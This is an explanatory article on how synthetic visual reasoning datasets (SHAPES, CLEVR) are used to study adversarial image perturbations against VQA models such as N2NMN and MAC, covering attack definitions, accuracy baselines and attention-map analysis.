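# Synthetic visual reasoning datasets in the study of adversarial vulnerability: what SHAPES and CLEVR show, and what carries over to photographs

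## The datasets, the models and the attacks

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a question about it, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?", and returns a short answer, here yes or no. The best-known VQA datasets consist of photographs. For SHAPES and CLEVR, a computer program drew the images and generated the questions, so the makers know exactly what every scene contains. The images show only simple geometric objects.

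SHAPES and CLEVR began as tests of reasoning. Researchers who study adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to make a model err even though the correct answer stays the same) later adopted them for three reasons. First, models make few ordinary errors on these scenes, so when a model errs after an alteration, the alteration is the likely cause. Second, a program can recompute the correct answer after any change to the scene. Third, a model's attention map, which shows how much weight it gives each image region while answering, is fairly easy to read when the image contains a handful of objects on a plain background. Whether the findings also hold for photographs is harder to establish, and depends largely on how the datasets were made and exactly how the attacks alter them.

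### SHAPES

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, introduced SHAPES because they found that most questions in the existing photograph datasets needed only one or two facts from the image. Each SHAPES picture is 30 by 30 pixels and shows coloured shapes on a 3 by 3 grid. According to the survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), the shapes are circles, squares and triangles, small or big, in red, green or blue. Each question combines two to four attributes, object types or relationships, and the answer is always yes or no.

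Andreas and colleagues chose yes/no answers so that a model could not do well by guessing the most common answer. This worked only in part, since always giving the most common answer still scores 63.0% in their results. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) therefore goes too far in calling SHAPES completely balanced and free of bias.

The paper's model, a neural module network, assembles small networks, called modules, into a layout that suits the question. The paper's own example asks whether there is a red shape above a circle. Suppose the image is a grid with a red square in the top left cell, a blue circle directly below it and green triangles everywhere else. One module produces a heatmap that is high wherever the image is red, which here is the top left cell. Another does the same for circles and marks the cell below. A third shifts the circle heatmap up, so that it also covers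 the top left cell. A fourth keeps only the region where the red heatmap and the shifted one overlap, and a final module checks whether anything is left. The top left cell is left, so the answer is yes. The modules' names are only labels. Nobody programs the "red" module to detect red; it learns to do so by training on pictures, questions and answers.

Surveys disagree about how many pictures SHAPES contains. *Visual Question Answering* counts 64, with all 244 questions asked about each of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) gives 64 in its text and 15.5K in its table. The original paper reports 244 questions and 15,616 images. Since 15,616 is 244 × 64, each question probably comes with 64 pictures of its own, and the surveys probably took 64 for the total. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), three of whom had also worked on the original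 paper, describe the same 15,616 as image-question pairs in *Learning to Reason*. *Structured Attentions for Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports 14,592 training pairs and 1,024 test pairs, or 228 × 64 and 16 × 64, as expected if each question goes to one side of the split together with all its pictures.

This matters for an attack experiment because results on 15,616 pairs drawn from only 64 pictures would be weak evidence of how an attack performs on a new picture. The number of questions really is small, though, and 16 of them would make up the whole test set.

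### CLEVR

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset similar in spirit to SHAPES but far larger and more varied. The name stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning and honours Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Johnson and colleagues suspected that VQA models also relied on cues. If most of a dataset's questions about what covers the ground are paired with pictures of snow, a model can answer "snow" without understanding the scene.

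CLEVR contains 100,000 images, of which 70,000 are for training, 15,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. It has 999,968 questions, 853,554 of them unique (later papers sometimes give the smaller figure as the total). Each scene holds three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, made of shiny "metal" or matte "rubber", and in one of eight colours, which gives 96 possible kinds of object.

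The generator randomly samples a scene graph, which lists the objects with their attributes and relations. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the scene with small random shifts of the camera and lights. No two objects may intersect, and every object must be at least partly visible. The centres of any two objects must also be a small distance apart in the picture, so that it is clear which is further left. Spatial words are defined geometrically, also to avoid ambiguity. The generator projects the camera's viewing direction onto the ground, and one object is "behind" another if it lies further along that line. "In front", "left" and "right" are defined similarly. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that everyday use of these prepositions is more complicated.

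Behind each question stands a functional program, a sequence of operations on the scene graph that yields the answer. Suppose a scene contains, from left to right, a large red metal cube, a small blue rubber sphere, a small green rubber cube and a large grey metal cylinder. The question is "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" In a notation close to CLEVR's own, the program reads

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(right, unique(filter_shape(sphere, scene()))))))`

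and runs from the inside outwards:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the whole scene | all four objects |
| Keep the spheres | the blue sphere |
| Check that exactly one object is left | the blue sphere |
| Collect everything to its right | the green cube, the grey cylinder |
| Keep the cubes | the green cube |
| Check that exactly one object is left | the green cube |
| Read off its colour | green |

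If the positions of the two cubes are swapped in the scene graph, rerunning the program returns "red" without anyone having to look at the new picture.

The same scene shows why the generator cannot fill in words at random. If a cube replaced the grey cylinder, two cubes would lie to the right of the sphere and the question would have no single answer. Johnson and colleagues call such a question ill-posed. If the red cube were missing, the scene would contain only one cube and a model could ignore the sphere, which would make the question what they call degenerate. The generator searches for combinations of words that avoid both faults, and uses the scene graph to discard early the branches of the search that cannot produce a valid question.

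The wording comes from 90 question families. Each family has one template for the program and, on average, four for the English sentence, some of them rewritten by crowd workers. The generator discards questions within each family until the possible answers are about equally frequent. A model given only the question, without the image, serves as a check on this. It scores close to 50% on questions about size, 12.5% on colour, 50% on material and 33.3% on shape, the same as blind guessing.

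The *CLEVR* test split comes without answers and programs, according to the dataset's documentation on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and data). Experimenters who want to modify scenes and need this information have to use the training or validation questions, or make new ones. Stanford's official *CLEVR* page links to the generation code, which renders new images and writes questions for them.

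*An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) objects that SHAPES and CLEVR demand much language reasoning but little vision from a model, because simple geometric objects are easy to recognise. This seems fair, since Johnson and colleagues deliberately kept CLEVR's objects simple to isolate reasoning. But an attack on the image targets vision, the part of the task that these datasets make easiest. Johnson and colleagues recommend using CLEVR alongside other VQA datasets, and Andreas and colleagues regard success on SHAPES as necessary but not sufficient for robust question answering.

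### VQA v2.0

The usual contrast is VQA v2.0, a dataset of photographs with questions and answers written by people. The official VQA site lists 443,757 training questions, 214,354 for validation and 447,793 for testing, with ten human answers for each training and validation question. Its predecessor paired about 204,721 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with three questions each. One question from that earlier version, which Andreas and colleagues quote because their parser garbled it, is "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" A list of the objects in the photograph and their positions would not be enough to answer it. VQA has no functional programs, as Hu and colleagues point out, so nobody can edit a photograph and have a program compute the new answer. The ten people may also disagree, so whether an attack counts as successful depends on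 the rule for scoring their answers.

### How two of the models reach an answer

Attack experiments on these datasets use two models in particular. One is the end-to-end module network (N2NMN) of Hu and colleagues, which grew out of the module network described above. The original network used an off-the-shelf grammatical parser to choose its layout, and Johnson and colleagues found that a successor's parsing rules did not work for CLEVR's complex questions. N2NMN instead learns to choose the layout.

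A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, encodes the words of the question. A second recurrent network then outputs a sequence of module names. For each module, it also assigns a weight αᵢ to each question word, and the weighted average of the word vectors, x_txt = Σ αᵢwᵢ, specifies what the module should look for. For "how many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" the layout is count(relocate(find())), where find receives a vector that mostly represents "matte ball" and relocate receives one for "size".

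The model processes the image separately. For CLEVR, Hu and colleagues resize the picture to 480 by 320 pixels and pass it through VGG-16, a network pretrained on photographs, which returns a grid of 15 by 10 cells with 512 features per cell. They add two coordinates to each cell's features so that the modules can distinguish left from right. The find module compares each cell with its text vector and outputs an attention map. Relocate takes a map, sums the features under it, and produces a new map of attention elsewhere in the image. Other modules intersect two maps by taking the smaller value in each cell, or join them by taking the larger. Count and exist compute an answer from the map alone, whereas describe and compare also use the visual features under it. In an example much like the matte-ball question, the first map picks out a green matte ball, the next covers the other objects of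 its size, and the model answers four.

N2NMN is trained in two stages. It first learns to imitate layouts that Hu and colleagues derived from CLEVR's functional programs using hand-written rules. The second stage replaces imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own layouts and training favours those that lead to correct answers. At test time it needs only the question and the image.

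The memory, attention and composition network (MAC) has no separate modules to assemble. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, string together a fixed number of cells with the same structure, and each cell performs one step. A step has three parts:

- The control unit spreads weights over the words of the question. The weighted average of the word vectors, cᵢ, represents the operation for this step.
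- The read unit scores each of 196 image regions (a grid of 14 by 14) for relevance to that operation, taking into account what the model has found so far. The scores become weights that sum to one, and the weighted average of the regions is the retrieved information, rᵢ.
- The write unit merges rᵢ with the previous memory mᵢ₋₁ into a new memory. In the simplest version this is a single linear transformation, mᵢ = W[rᵢ, mᵢ₋₁] + b.

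After the last step, a small classifier takes the question and the final memory and outputs a probability for every possible answer. In one of Hudson and Manning's examples, the question identifies an object only through its relation to other objects. The weights fall on a tiny blue block in the first step, on the cyan sphere in front of it in the second, and on a purple cylinder, the object being asked about, in the third. MAC learns this from questions, images and answers, without functional programs.

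N2NMN computes its layout from the question alone, and MAC computes its control states the same way. So a change to the pixels cannot alter which operations either model carries out, or in what order. It can only alter the results of those operations. If an attacked model counts the wrong objects, it is still counting, and the error lies somewhere between the pixels and the final answer.

### What an attack is

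Write x for the image, q for the question, y for the correct answer and f(x, q) for the answer the model gives. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ, an array of small changes to the pixel values, such that

f(x + δ, q) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer t beforehand and succeeds only if f(x + δ, q) = t. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Under the maximum norm, the most common measure of size, no pixel value may change by more than ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. An attacker may also accept further restrictions, such as keeping δ at zero on every pixel that belongs to an object.

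The definition also requires that y still be the correct answer after the change, which the formula leaves out. Researchers mostly take this for granted when the change is faint noise. For larger changes it has to be checked, and in CLEVR the functional program can do this if the change is made to the scene graph. It also makes sense to require that the model answered correctly before the attack. Otherwise, mistakes that the model would have made anyway inflate the attack success rate (the share of attacked items on which the attack reaches its stated goal).

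On SHAPES, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. CLEVR has 28 possible answers: yes and no, the counts from zero to ten, eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials. Each question therefore has 27 possible targets, including some that are the wrong kind of answer. A model like MAC assigns a probability to every answer whatever the question, so an attacker can try to make it answer "cube" when the question asks for a colour. This is presumably harder than changing its answer from green to blue.

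How does anyone find δ? The standard tool is the gradient step. During training, a procedure measures how wrong the model's answer is by a number called the loss, which is large when the correct answer gets a low probability. It computes how the loss would change if each of the model's weights went up slightly (this is the gradient) and then moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. An attacker uses the same machinery the other way round. The weights stay as they are, the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, and each pixel moves a little in the direction that makes the loss larger:

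x_new = x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x_old, q, y)).

The step size is α. After each step, the attacker trims the total change back to ε if it exceeds that budget, then repeats the step from the new image. A single step of size ε is called the fast gradient sign method, and the repeated version is called projected gradient descent. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with t instead of y and changes the pixels to reduce it.

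A simplified case shows why tiny changes can be enough. A SHAPES picture consists of 2,700 numbers (30 × 30 pixels with three colour values each). Suppose the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one were a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of average magnitude 0.01. Changing one number by 0.03 would shift the sum by only about 0.0003, but changing all 2,700 by 0.03, each in the direction that lowers the sum, would lower it by 0.81. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave roughly linearly close to a given image, and repeating the step makes up for some of the difference.

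All this assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient. This is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and questions and see the model's answers, sometimes with their probabilities. If the probabilities are available, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel value up and down and recording the effect. At two queries per value, one step takes 5,400 queries for a SHAPES picture and 921,600 for a CLEVR picture of 480 by 320 pixels, so attackers usually make rougher estimates from random directions, which take fewer queries, or use another kind of search. They can also build the adversarial example against a model whose weights they do have and hope that it also fools the target model. Researchers call this cross-model transfer.

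A failed white-box attack is better evidence of robustness than a failed black-box attack, which may simply have run out of queries. Even a white-box failure is not proof, because the gradient leads to some δ within the budget, and a different starting point or a longer search might have led to one that works.

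## What near-perfect accuracy lets an experimenter conclude

If a model answers almost every question about unaltered scenes correctly but gets most wrong after an attack on the images, the attack must have caused nearly all of those errors. The same number of errors is much weaker evidence of the attack's effect when the model often errs without one.

In a hypothetical example, two models answer the same 1,000 questions before and after an attack, and each gets 700 wrong after the attack.

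| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 10 | 350 |
| Correct before the attack | 990 | 650 |
| Wrong after the attack | 700 | 700 |
| Correct answers that the attack overturned | 690 to 700 | 350 to 650 |
| The same as a share of the correct answers | 69.7% to 70.7% | 53.8% to 100% |

The ranges arise because the totals do not show how many of each model's original errors remain after the attack. Model A had only 10 errors, so at least 690 of its 700 wrong answers are new, and all 700 are new if the attack corrected those 10. Model B had 350 errors. If they all remain, only 350 of its 700 wrong answers are new. But the attack may instead have changed all 650 correct answers to wrong ones, in which case 650 errors are new, 50 are original, and the other 300 original errors have been corrected.

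With N questions, e₀ errors before the attack and e₁ after it (at least as many), the number k of overturned answers satisfies

e₁ − e₀ ≤ k ≤ min(e₁, N − e₀).

The range is never wider than e₀, so a model with few errors to begin with leaves little room for doubt.

On a yes/no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so an attack designed only to change the model's current answer will regularly correct errors. An attack that increases the loss for the correct answer pushes wrong answers further from being right, so with that kind of attack the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

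### Attacking only the questions a model gets right

An experimenter can attack only the questions that the model answered correctly at the start. This gives model B a single attack success rate, but it does not make model B comparable to model A.

The questions left after discarding those a model gets wrong are easier than the full set. Hu and colleagues report that N2NMN correctly answers 93.1% of CLEVR's questions about size but only 68.5% of its counting questions. Discarding its errors would therefore remove a larger share of the counting questions, probably starting with those about crowded scenes. If attacks are also less likely to change the answers to easy questions, a weak model will seem more robust than it is. Comparing two models only on questions that both answer correctly removes this unfairness but leaves their robustness on harder questions unmeasured.

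On photographs, it is also less clear which answers count as correct. The usual VQA scoring rule gives an answer full credit if about three or more of the ten people who answered the question gave it. Suppose six people wrote "blue" and four wrote "green". A model that switches from blue to green under attack loses no accuracy, although the attack changed its answer. If nine people wrote "sofa" and one wrote "couch", a model that switches from sofa to couch loses most of its credit, although it has made no mistake. Selecting only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack does not help in either case.

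People disagree about the answers to visual questions for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people. Annotators recorded why the ten answers to a question might differ, and their reasons include blurred or badly lit images, too little evidence in the picture, ambiguous questions and questions of taste.

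*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for logical rules that derive answers from scene annotations instead of pixels. A set of 64 hand-written rules reaches the official answer to all 200 CLEVR questions tried, while a set of 57 reaches 77.5% on GQA, a dataset of photographs with annotated objects and relations. Incomplete rules may explain part of the shortfall, so the remaining 22.5% does not measure how often GQA's official answers are wrong. Still, experimenters who use photographs to study attacks have no answer key as dependable as CLEVR's.

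Lucky guesses also pass for robustness, because a model that answers from the question alone is unaffected by changes to the image. In figures that Hudson and Manning compile, a model that never sees the image still scores 46.8% on CLEVR, and 69.8% on its questions that compare two numbers. Always giving the most frequent answer for the type of question scores 41.8%. A model with 98.9% accuracy must use the image for a large share of its answers, since guessing scores far lower. Accuracy of 65% on photographs is much weaker evidence that a model uses the image. Hu and colleagues note that a model can do quite well on many VQA questions by memorising which answers go with which questions, and *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) cites earlier work that found VQA models relying heavily on such patterns whatever the image showed.

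*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes, among other checks for shortcuts, VQA-CP, which redistributes the VQA questions so that the usual answers differ between training and test. An experimenter can also pair each question with an unrelated picture and set aside the questions the model still answers correctly, though this will also remove many yes/no questions that the model guessed correctly by chance.

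### How accurate the attacked models are

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test questions that a model answers correctly. It varies more among the models researchers commonly build for CLEVR than you would expect from the case for using the dataset. The table also includes the module network from *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018), whose modules mostly pass attention maps to one another.

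| Model | SHAPES | CLEVR | VQA photographs (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | 100% | 83.7% | 64.9% |
| MAC | – | 98.9% | – |
| Transparency by Design | – | 99.1% | – |

N2NMN scores 100% on SHAPES if it first learns from expert layouts, and 96.19% if it has to find the layouts itself. On CLEVR its accuracy is 83.7%, which is not near-perfect. Mascharka and colleagues list 88.8%, but this looks like a copying slip, because the same row of their table has 88.8% for questions that compare attributes, and Hudson and Manning also give 83.7% overall.

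In the example above, MAC and Transparency by Design correspond almost exactly to model A, and N2NMN on photographs is close to model B. N2NMN on CLEVR lies between them, with 163 errors per 1,000 questions before an attack. If an attack raised that to 700, it would have overturned between 64.2% and 83.6% of the initially correct answers. An experimenter who attacks N2NMN on CLEVR therefore cannot rely on the dataset's reputation for being easy, and has to report how many of the initially correct answers became wrong.

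A published score does not apply to every copy of a model. In Hudson and Manning's experiments, MAC trained on a tenth of the CLEVR questions averages 85.5%, so anyone who trains a version on less data needs to measure its clean accuracy. Most of the fully trained model's remaining errors are off-by-one counts or involve heavily hidden objects.

When there are many possible answers, evidence from targeted attacks depends less on clean accuracy. A model that errs a third of the time still rarely gives the one wrong answer an attacker chose in advance, so a high success rate is convincing even without near-perfect accuracy. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017), for example, reports 100% success against N2NMN on a small set of VQA photographs. This argument does not apply to SHAPES, whose questions have only yes/no answers.

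### Correct answers without sound reasoning

Two variants of CLEVR, one with different images and one with different questions, give reason to doubt that a high-scoring model was reasoning properly before the attack disrupted it.

CLEVR-CoGenT withholds certain combinations of shape and colour during training. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap colours. A model that has learned what a cube is should recognise a cyan one, since it has seen both cubes and cyan objects. Mascharka and colleagues trained their model on condition A, and it scored 98.8% on condition A and 75.4% on condition B.

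The model did worse in condition B because it had learned to recognise shapes partly by their colour, which works as long as the colours stay the same. Its probability of identifying a shape correctly fell from 0.90 in condition A to 0.22 in condition B, while for colour it fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. When the model searched for cubes, its attention map missed a cyan cube and partly covered a brown cylinder. Further training on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from condition B raised its score there to 96.3%, and it still scored 96.9% on condition A.

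Suppose an attacker shifted the tint of a cube and the original model then failed to find the cube. The attack would have caused the error, as the attribution argument requires, but it would not have broken a sound procedure for recognising cubes, because the model never had one. Ordinary CLEVR does not tie colour to shape, so a model trained on it need not have this weakness, though it may have others that cannot be detected from its test score.

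*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) kept CLEVR's images and recombined familiar parts of its questions. Some CLEVR questions use phrases that match objects by a property, such as "the same size as the brown cube". In questions that compare two objects, however, CLEVR uses only phrases that pick out an object by its position, and never these matching phrases. *CLOSURE* has seven sets of questions that put matching phrases where CLEVR never does, with 3,600 test questions in each set.

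They tested MAC along with NS-VQA, which translates the question into a program and the image into a list of objects, then runs the program on the list. NS-VQA's reported accuracy on CLEVR is 99.8%. These are their averages over several training runs, without any training on the new questions:

| What the question combines | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| A matching phrase that contains a positional one | 99.0% | 98.3% |
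| A positional phrase that contains a matching one | 76.8% | 97.3% |
| A comparison with a matching phrase | 65.3% | 96.1% |
| A comparison with a matching and a positional phrase | 66.2% | 95.4% |
| "Or" with a matching phrase | 75.2% | 69.5% |
| "Or" with a matching and a positional phrase | 70.4% | 50.4% |
| "And" with a matching and a positional phrase | 63.7% | 33.3% |

The comparison questions are yes-or-no, so MAC's 65% on them is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. MAC's results also vary a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in the last row. Copies of MAC that perform almost identically on CLEVR can evidently differ quite a lot as models.

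NS-VQA's failures come from the part that reads the question, its program generator, which is the only part that learns. But when Bahdanau and colleagues gave an older kind of module network the correct programs, it still did worse than on comparable CLEVR questions in six of the seven sets, and got 44.8% on "or" with a matching phrase. Its modules had learned to work only in the arrangements used in training.

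When an experimenter writes new questions for modified scenes, the near-perfect clean accuracy no longer applies if those questions stray from CLEVR's own templates, even if every word is familiar. Questions that people wrote freely about CLEVR images are harder still. Hudson and Manning report that MAC answers 57.4% of them correctly before training on such questions and 81.5% afterwards.

### General vision-language models

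MAC and N2NMN were trained on CLEVR itself. General vision-language models are trained on large, mixed collections of images and text and answer in free-form text, so there is no particular reason to expect 99% accuracy from them. Wang and colleagues tested seven such models on questions about CLEVR scenes. They wrote the questions with their own templates and kept the 462 whose answers they had verified against the scene graph.

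| Model | Existence (129 questions) | Counting (150) | Attributes (127) | Relations (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.4% | 88.0% | 78.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.7% | 30.0% | 69.3% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.9% | 87.3% | 59.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.6% | 64.0% | 72.4% | 28.6% |
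| Gemma 4 12B | 79.8% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 21.4% |

Most of these models meet the near-perfect condition on questions about whether something exists, but only one meets it on counting, and none on attributes or relations. Some of the low scores may be due more to the scoring than to the models. An automatic scorer read only the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer, and Wang and colleagues did not check its scores against human ratings. It would be surprising if Qwen3.8-27B could not count a handful of objects that it detects so reliably, so perhaps it often had not given the number by the twentieth token.

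A second set of results supports this caution. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) rendered 100 scenes with CLEVR's software and asked five models how one object lies relative to another, both from the camera's position and from imagined positions around the scene. It scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model gives most of the correct relations and few wrong ones. Given the image, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.2 out of 100, GPT-5.2 scored 80.3, and Kimi K2.5 and two Qwen 3.5 models scored between 71.0 and 73.3. The imagined viewpoints make this task harder than ordinary CLEVR. Scores were 16.6 points higher for the camera's view than for the imagined ones, averaged over the models and three ways of presenting the scene.

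Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94.2% on spatial relations in one test and 33.9% in another that uses the same kind of scene. In the test with the higher score, Vellamcheti and colleagues gave credit for borderline relations and tagged the objects, so the models did not have to find "the small red cube". A general model's clean accuracy on CLEVR-type questions therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter asks and scores them. An attack study has to measure clean accuracy with the same prompts and scoring it uses for the attack.

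Some current models also make many errors on drawn images in other tests. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), which tests counting on arrays of up to 60 dots, Gemini 3.1 Pro is right 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 72%, and GPT-5 mini between 48% and 58%. These results are weak evidence about CLEVR scenes, which contain at most ten objects, but they show that a model can make many ordinary errors on simple shapes.

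A high score can also mislead, because the model may have been trained on the test questions. CLEVR's validation questions and answers have been public for years, and Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj point out that current models train on web-scale data that outsiders cannot inspect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by rendering new scenes.

Someone who needs near-perfect clean accuracy could also train a general model further on CLEVR. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo2 this way, on 158,226 questions built from CLEVR scenes, and leaves the vision encoder, which turns pixels into features, unchanged. Keeping the encoder unchanged would suit an attack study, since the attack enters through it, but the results would describe the retrained model and not the one in general use.

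Free-form answers, which MAC and N2NMN do not give, bring a further complication because they can be marked wrong for being cut short. Wang and colleagues altered the images and questions in various ways and counted 969 changes from a correct answer to a wrong one in 4,620 trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 775 of the 969, a limit on output length had cut the answer short, and only 370 of those 775 answers actually stated something wrong. The alterations may have made the model's answers longer, which is a different finding from making them wrong.

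Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes closest to the ideal case on the existence questions, answering all 129 correctly. Adding random noise to the pixels made 33 of those answers wrong, and blurring made 45 wrong. The alterations clearly caused these errors, but nobody had designed them to fool this model. Wang and colleagues chose their strength by eye, to have some effect without ruining the image. With near-perfect accuracy, an experimenter can attribute the errors to the alteration, but must also show that random noise of the same size does much less damage before attributing them to adversarial design.

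## What attention maps reveal about an attack

When an attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one, something goes wrong between the pixels and the answer, and attention maps let an experimenter look at some of the steps in between. MAC uses a function called the softmax to turn the scores s of its 196 image regions into attention weights w:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

If the region containing the relevant object scores 6 and the other 195 regions score 0, that region gets a weight of 0.67.

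Because the weights add up to one, each depends on every score. Suppose an attack raises the score of one other region from 0 to 7. That region's weight rises to 0.65 and the object's drops to 0.24, although the object's score has not changed. Mascharka and colleagues object to the softmax for a related reason. With a softmax, a model asked to find cars would give a single car a weight of one, but two cars only half each. Their model uses a sigmoid function, which maps each value separately to between zero and one. N2NMN applies a softmax to the words of the question, but its image maps come straight from a convolution, a small filter applied across the grid. Values from different models are therefore not comparable, and the natural baseline for an attacked image is the same model's map for the original image.

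Attention maps are easy to check in CLEVR. The functional program lists the objects that each operation should return, the scene graph gives their positions, and the background is plain grey. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, also obtained exact outlines by rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own colour. A program can then compute how much of a map's weight lies on a relevant object, such as a green cube. For a photograph, someone would have to draw the outlines by hand and decide which parts of the picture matter for the question.

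### Where an attack can act

Take the earlier scene with a red cube, a blue sphere, a green cube and a grey cylinder from left to right, and the question "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" The correct answer is green. Suppose an attacked model answers "red". There are three places where this could have happened:

- The attack moved the attention. The last map lies on the red cube, and the model reads that cube's colour correctly.
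- The attack left the map on the green cube but altered the image features there, so that the final step reads them as red.
- The attack changed the sequence of modules. Without the step that moves from the sphere to its right, for example, the model would look for cubes anywhere in the scene.

An attack on the image alone cannot change N2NMN's sequence of modules, because the layout depends only on the question. At test time, Hu and colleagues have the model search for the most probable layout instead of drawing one at random, so the same question should always produce the same layout. The model of Mascharka and colleagues also generates its program from the question. An experimenter can compare the layouts before and after the attack, and any difference would point to a bug or a changed question.

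A fixed layout gives less protection in models that mix the image and the question early. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) built a module network on LXMERT, which processes the words and image regions together. They supplied the correct layouts, so no attack could change those. But the word vectors that specify what each module looks for have already passed through LXMERT, so changing the pixels could presumably change those vectors.

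To tell moved attention from altered features, an experimenter can save the maps from the run on the original image and insert them into the run on the attacked image. The reverse swap is also informative. In the example, the results would be as follows:

| Map taken from | Features taken from | Answer if the attack moved the attention | Answer if the attack altered the features being read |
|---|---|---|---|
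| Original image | Original image | green | green |
| Attacked image | Attacked image | red | red |
| Original image | Attacked image | green | red |
| Attacked image | Original image | red | green |

In practice, both mixed runs may give the same answer. If both give "green", the attack needs both changes to succeed, and if both give "red", either change alone is enough.

Swapping in the original final map always restores the original answer for N2NMN's count and exist modules, because they compute the answer from the attention map alone, as y = Wᵀvec(a), where vec(a) is the list of the map's values plus their maximum and minimum. For these questions, it is more useful to insert an earlier map and see which step went wrong. The describe and compare modules also use image features, so swapping in the original final map may or may not restore the original answer.

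An attack can also change a count without visibly shifting attention. The count is based on a weighted sum over 150 cells, and small changes in many cells can add up, just as small changes to many pixels can. An experimenter therefore has to compare the numerical values in the two maps as well as how the maps look.

MAC is harder to test because it carries a memory from step to step. If the first map was wrong, correcting only the second leaves the effects of that error in memory. It makes sense to replace all the maps at once to see whether attention matters at all, and then one at a time.

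The test also needs a control, because an attack is tuned to one exact computation and almost any disturbance might break it. Suppose that inserting the original maps restores 600 of 1,000 overturned answers. If inserting the model's maps from other questions about the same scenes restores 150, only about 450 of the 600 can be attributed to using the right map.

### Transparency by Design

N2NMN's modules can learn to ignore a map they receive. Mascharka and colleagues designed theirs so that they have to use it. Every module that locates objects outputs a map, which they call an attention mask, and most modules that receive a mask first multiply the image features by it. An experimenter can therefore follow the model from "spheres" to "right of the sphere" to "cubes" and look at a mask after each step.

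They rendered 1,000 new images with 10,000 questions and measured how often the centre of an attended region fell on a correct object. Attending to the wrong things lowers precision, and missing the right ones lowers recall.

| Version of the model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 14 by 14 grid | 0.86 | 0.41 | 98.7% |
| With a penalty on attention | 0.92 | 0.90 | 98.5% |
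| With the penalty and a 28 by 28 grid | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.1% |

The original model's precision was low mainly because it attended faintly to the background. On the objects alone, precision was 0.95. Later modules could ignore the empty background, so training did not discourage the model from attending to it. Mascharka and colleagues added a very small penalty on the total amount of attention, and most of the stray attention disappeared. Stray attention on the background of an attacked image may therefore have been present before the attack, which matters particularly when the attack puts noise only on the background.

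Changing from a 14 by 14 grid to a 28 by 28 grid helped with objects that are close together. In one example, the model had to identify an object in the narrow space behind a blue rubber object and in front of a cyan cylinder. It wrongly answered "sphere" with the coarser grid, where the mask covered this space only roughly, but identified a cylinder with the finer one. The same limitation probably affects N2NMN, whose 15 by 10 grid gives each cell 32 by 32 pixels of a CLEVR picture. If two objects share a cell, the map cannot show which of them the model used.

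The penalty raised precision from 0.41 to 0.90 while accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. So a model can have near-perfect clean accuracy even when its attention maps are hard to read.

The masks also don't cover the final steps to the answer. The modules that read off a property or compare two properties output many numbers per cell, which can't usefully be drawn as a map. Mascharka and colleagues do not consider this a problem, since no region of the picture corresponds to "what shape". It is a gap for a study of attacks, because an attack on the features takes effect in these modules. The counting and existence modules in their model, unlike those in N2NMN, also receive the image features, so an attack could change a count without changing any mask.

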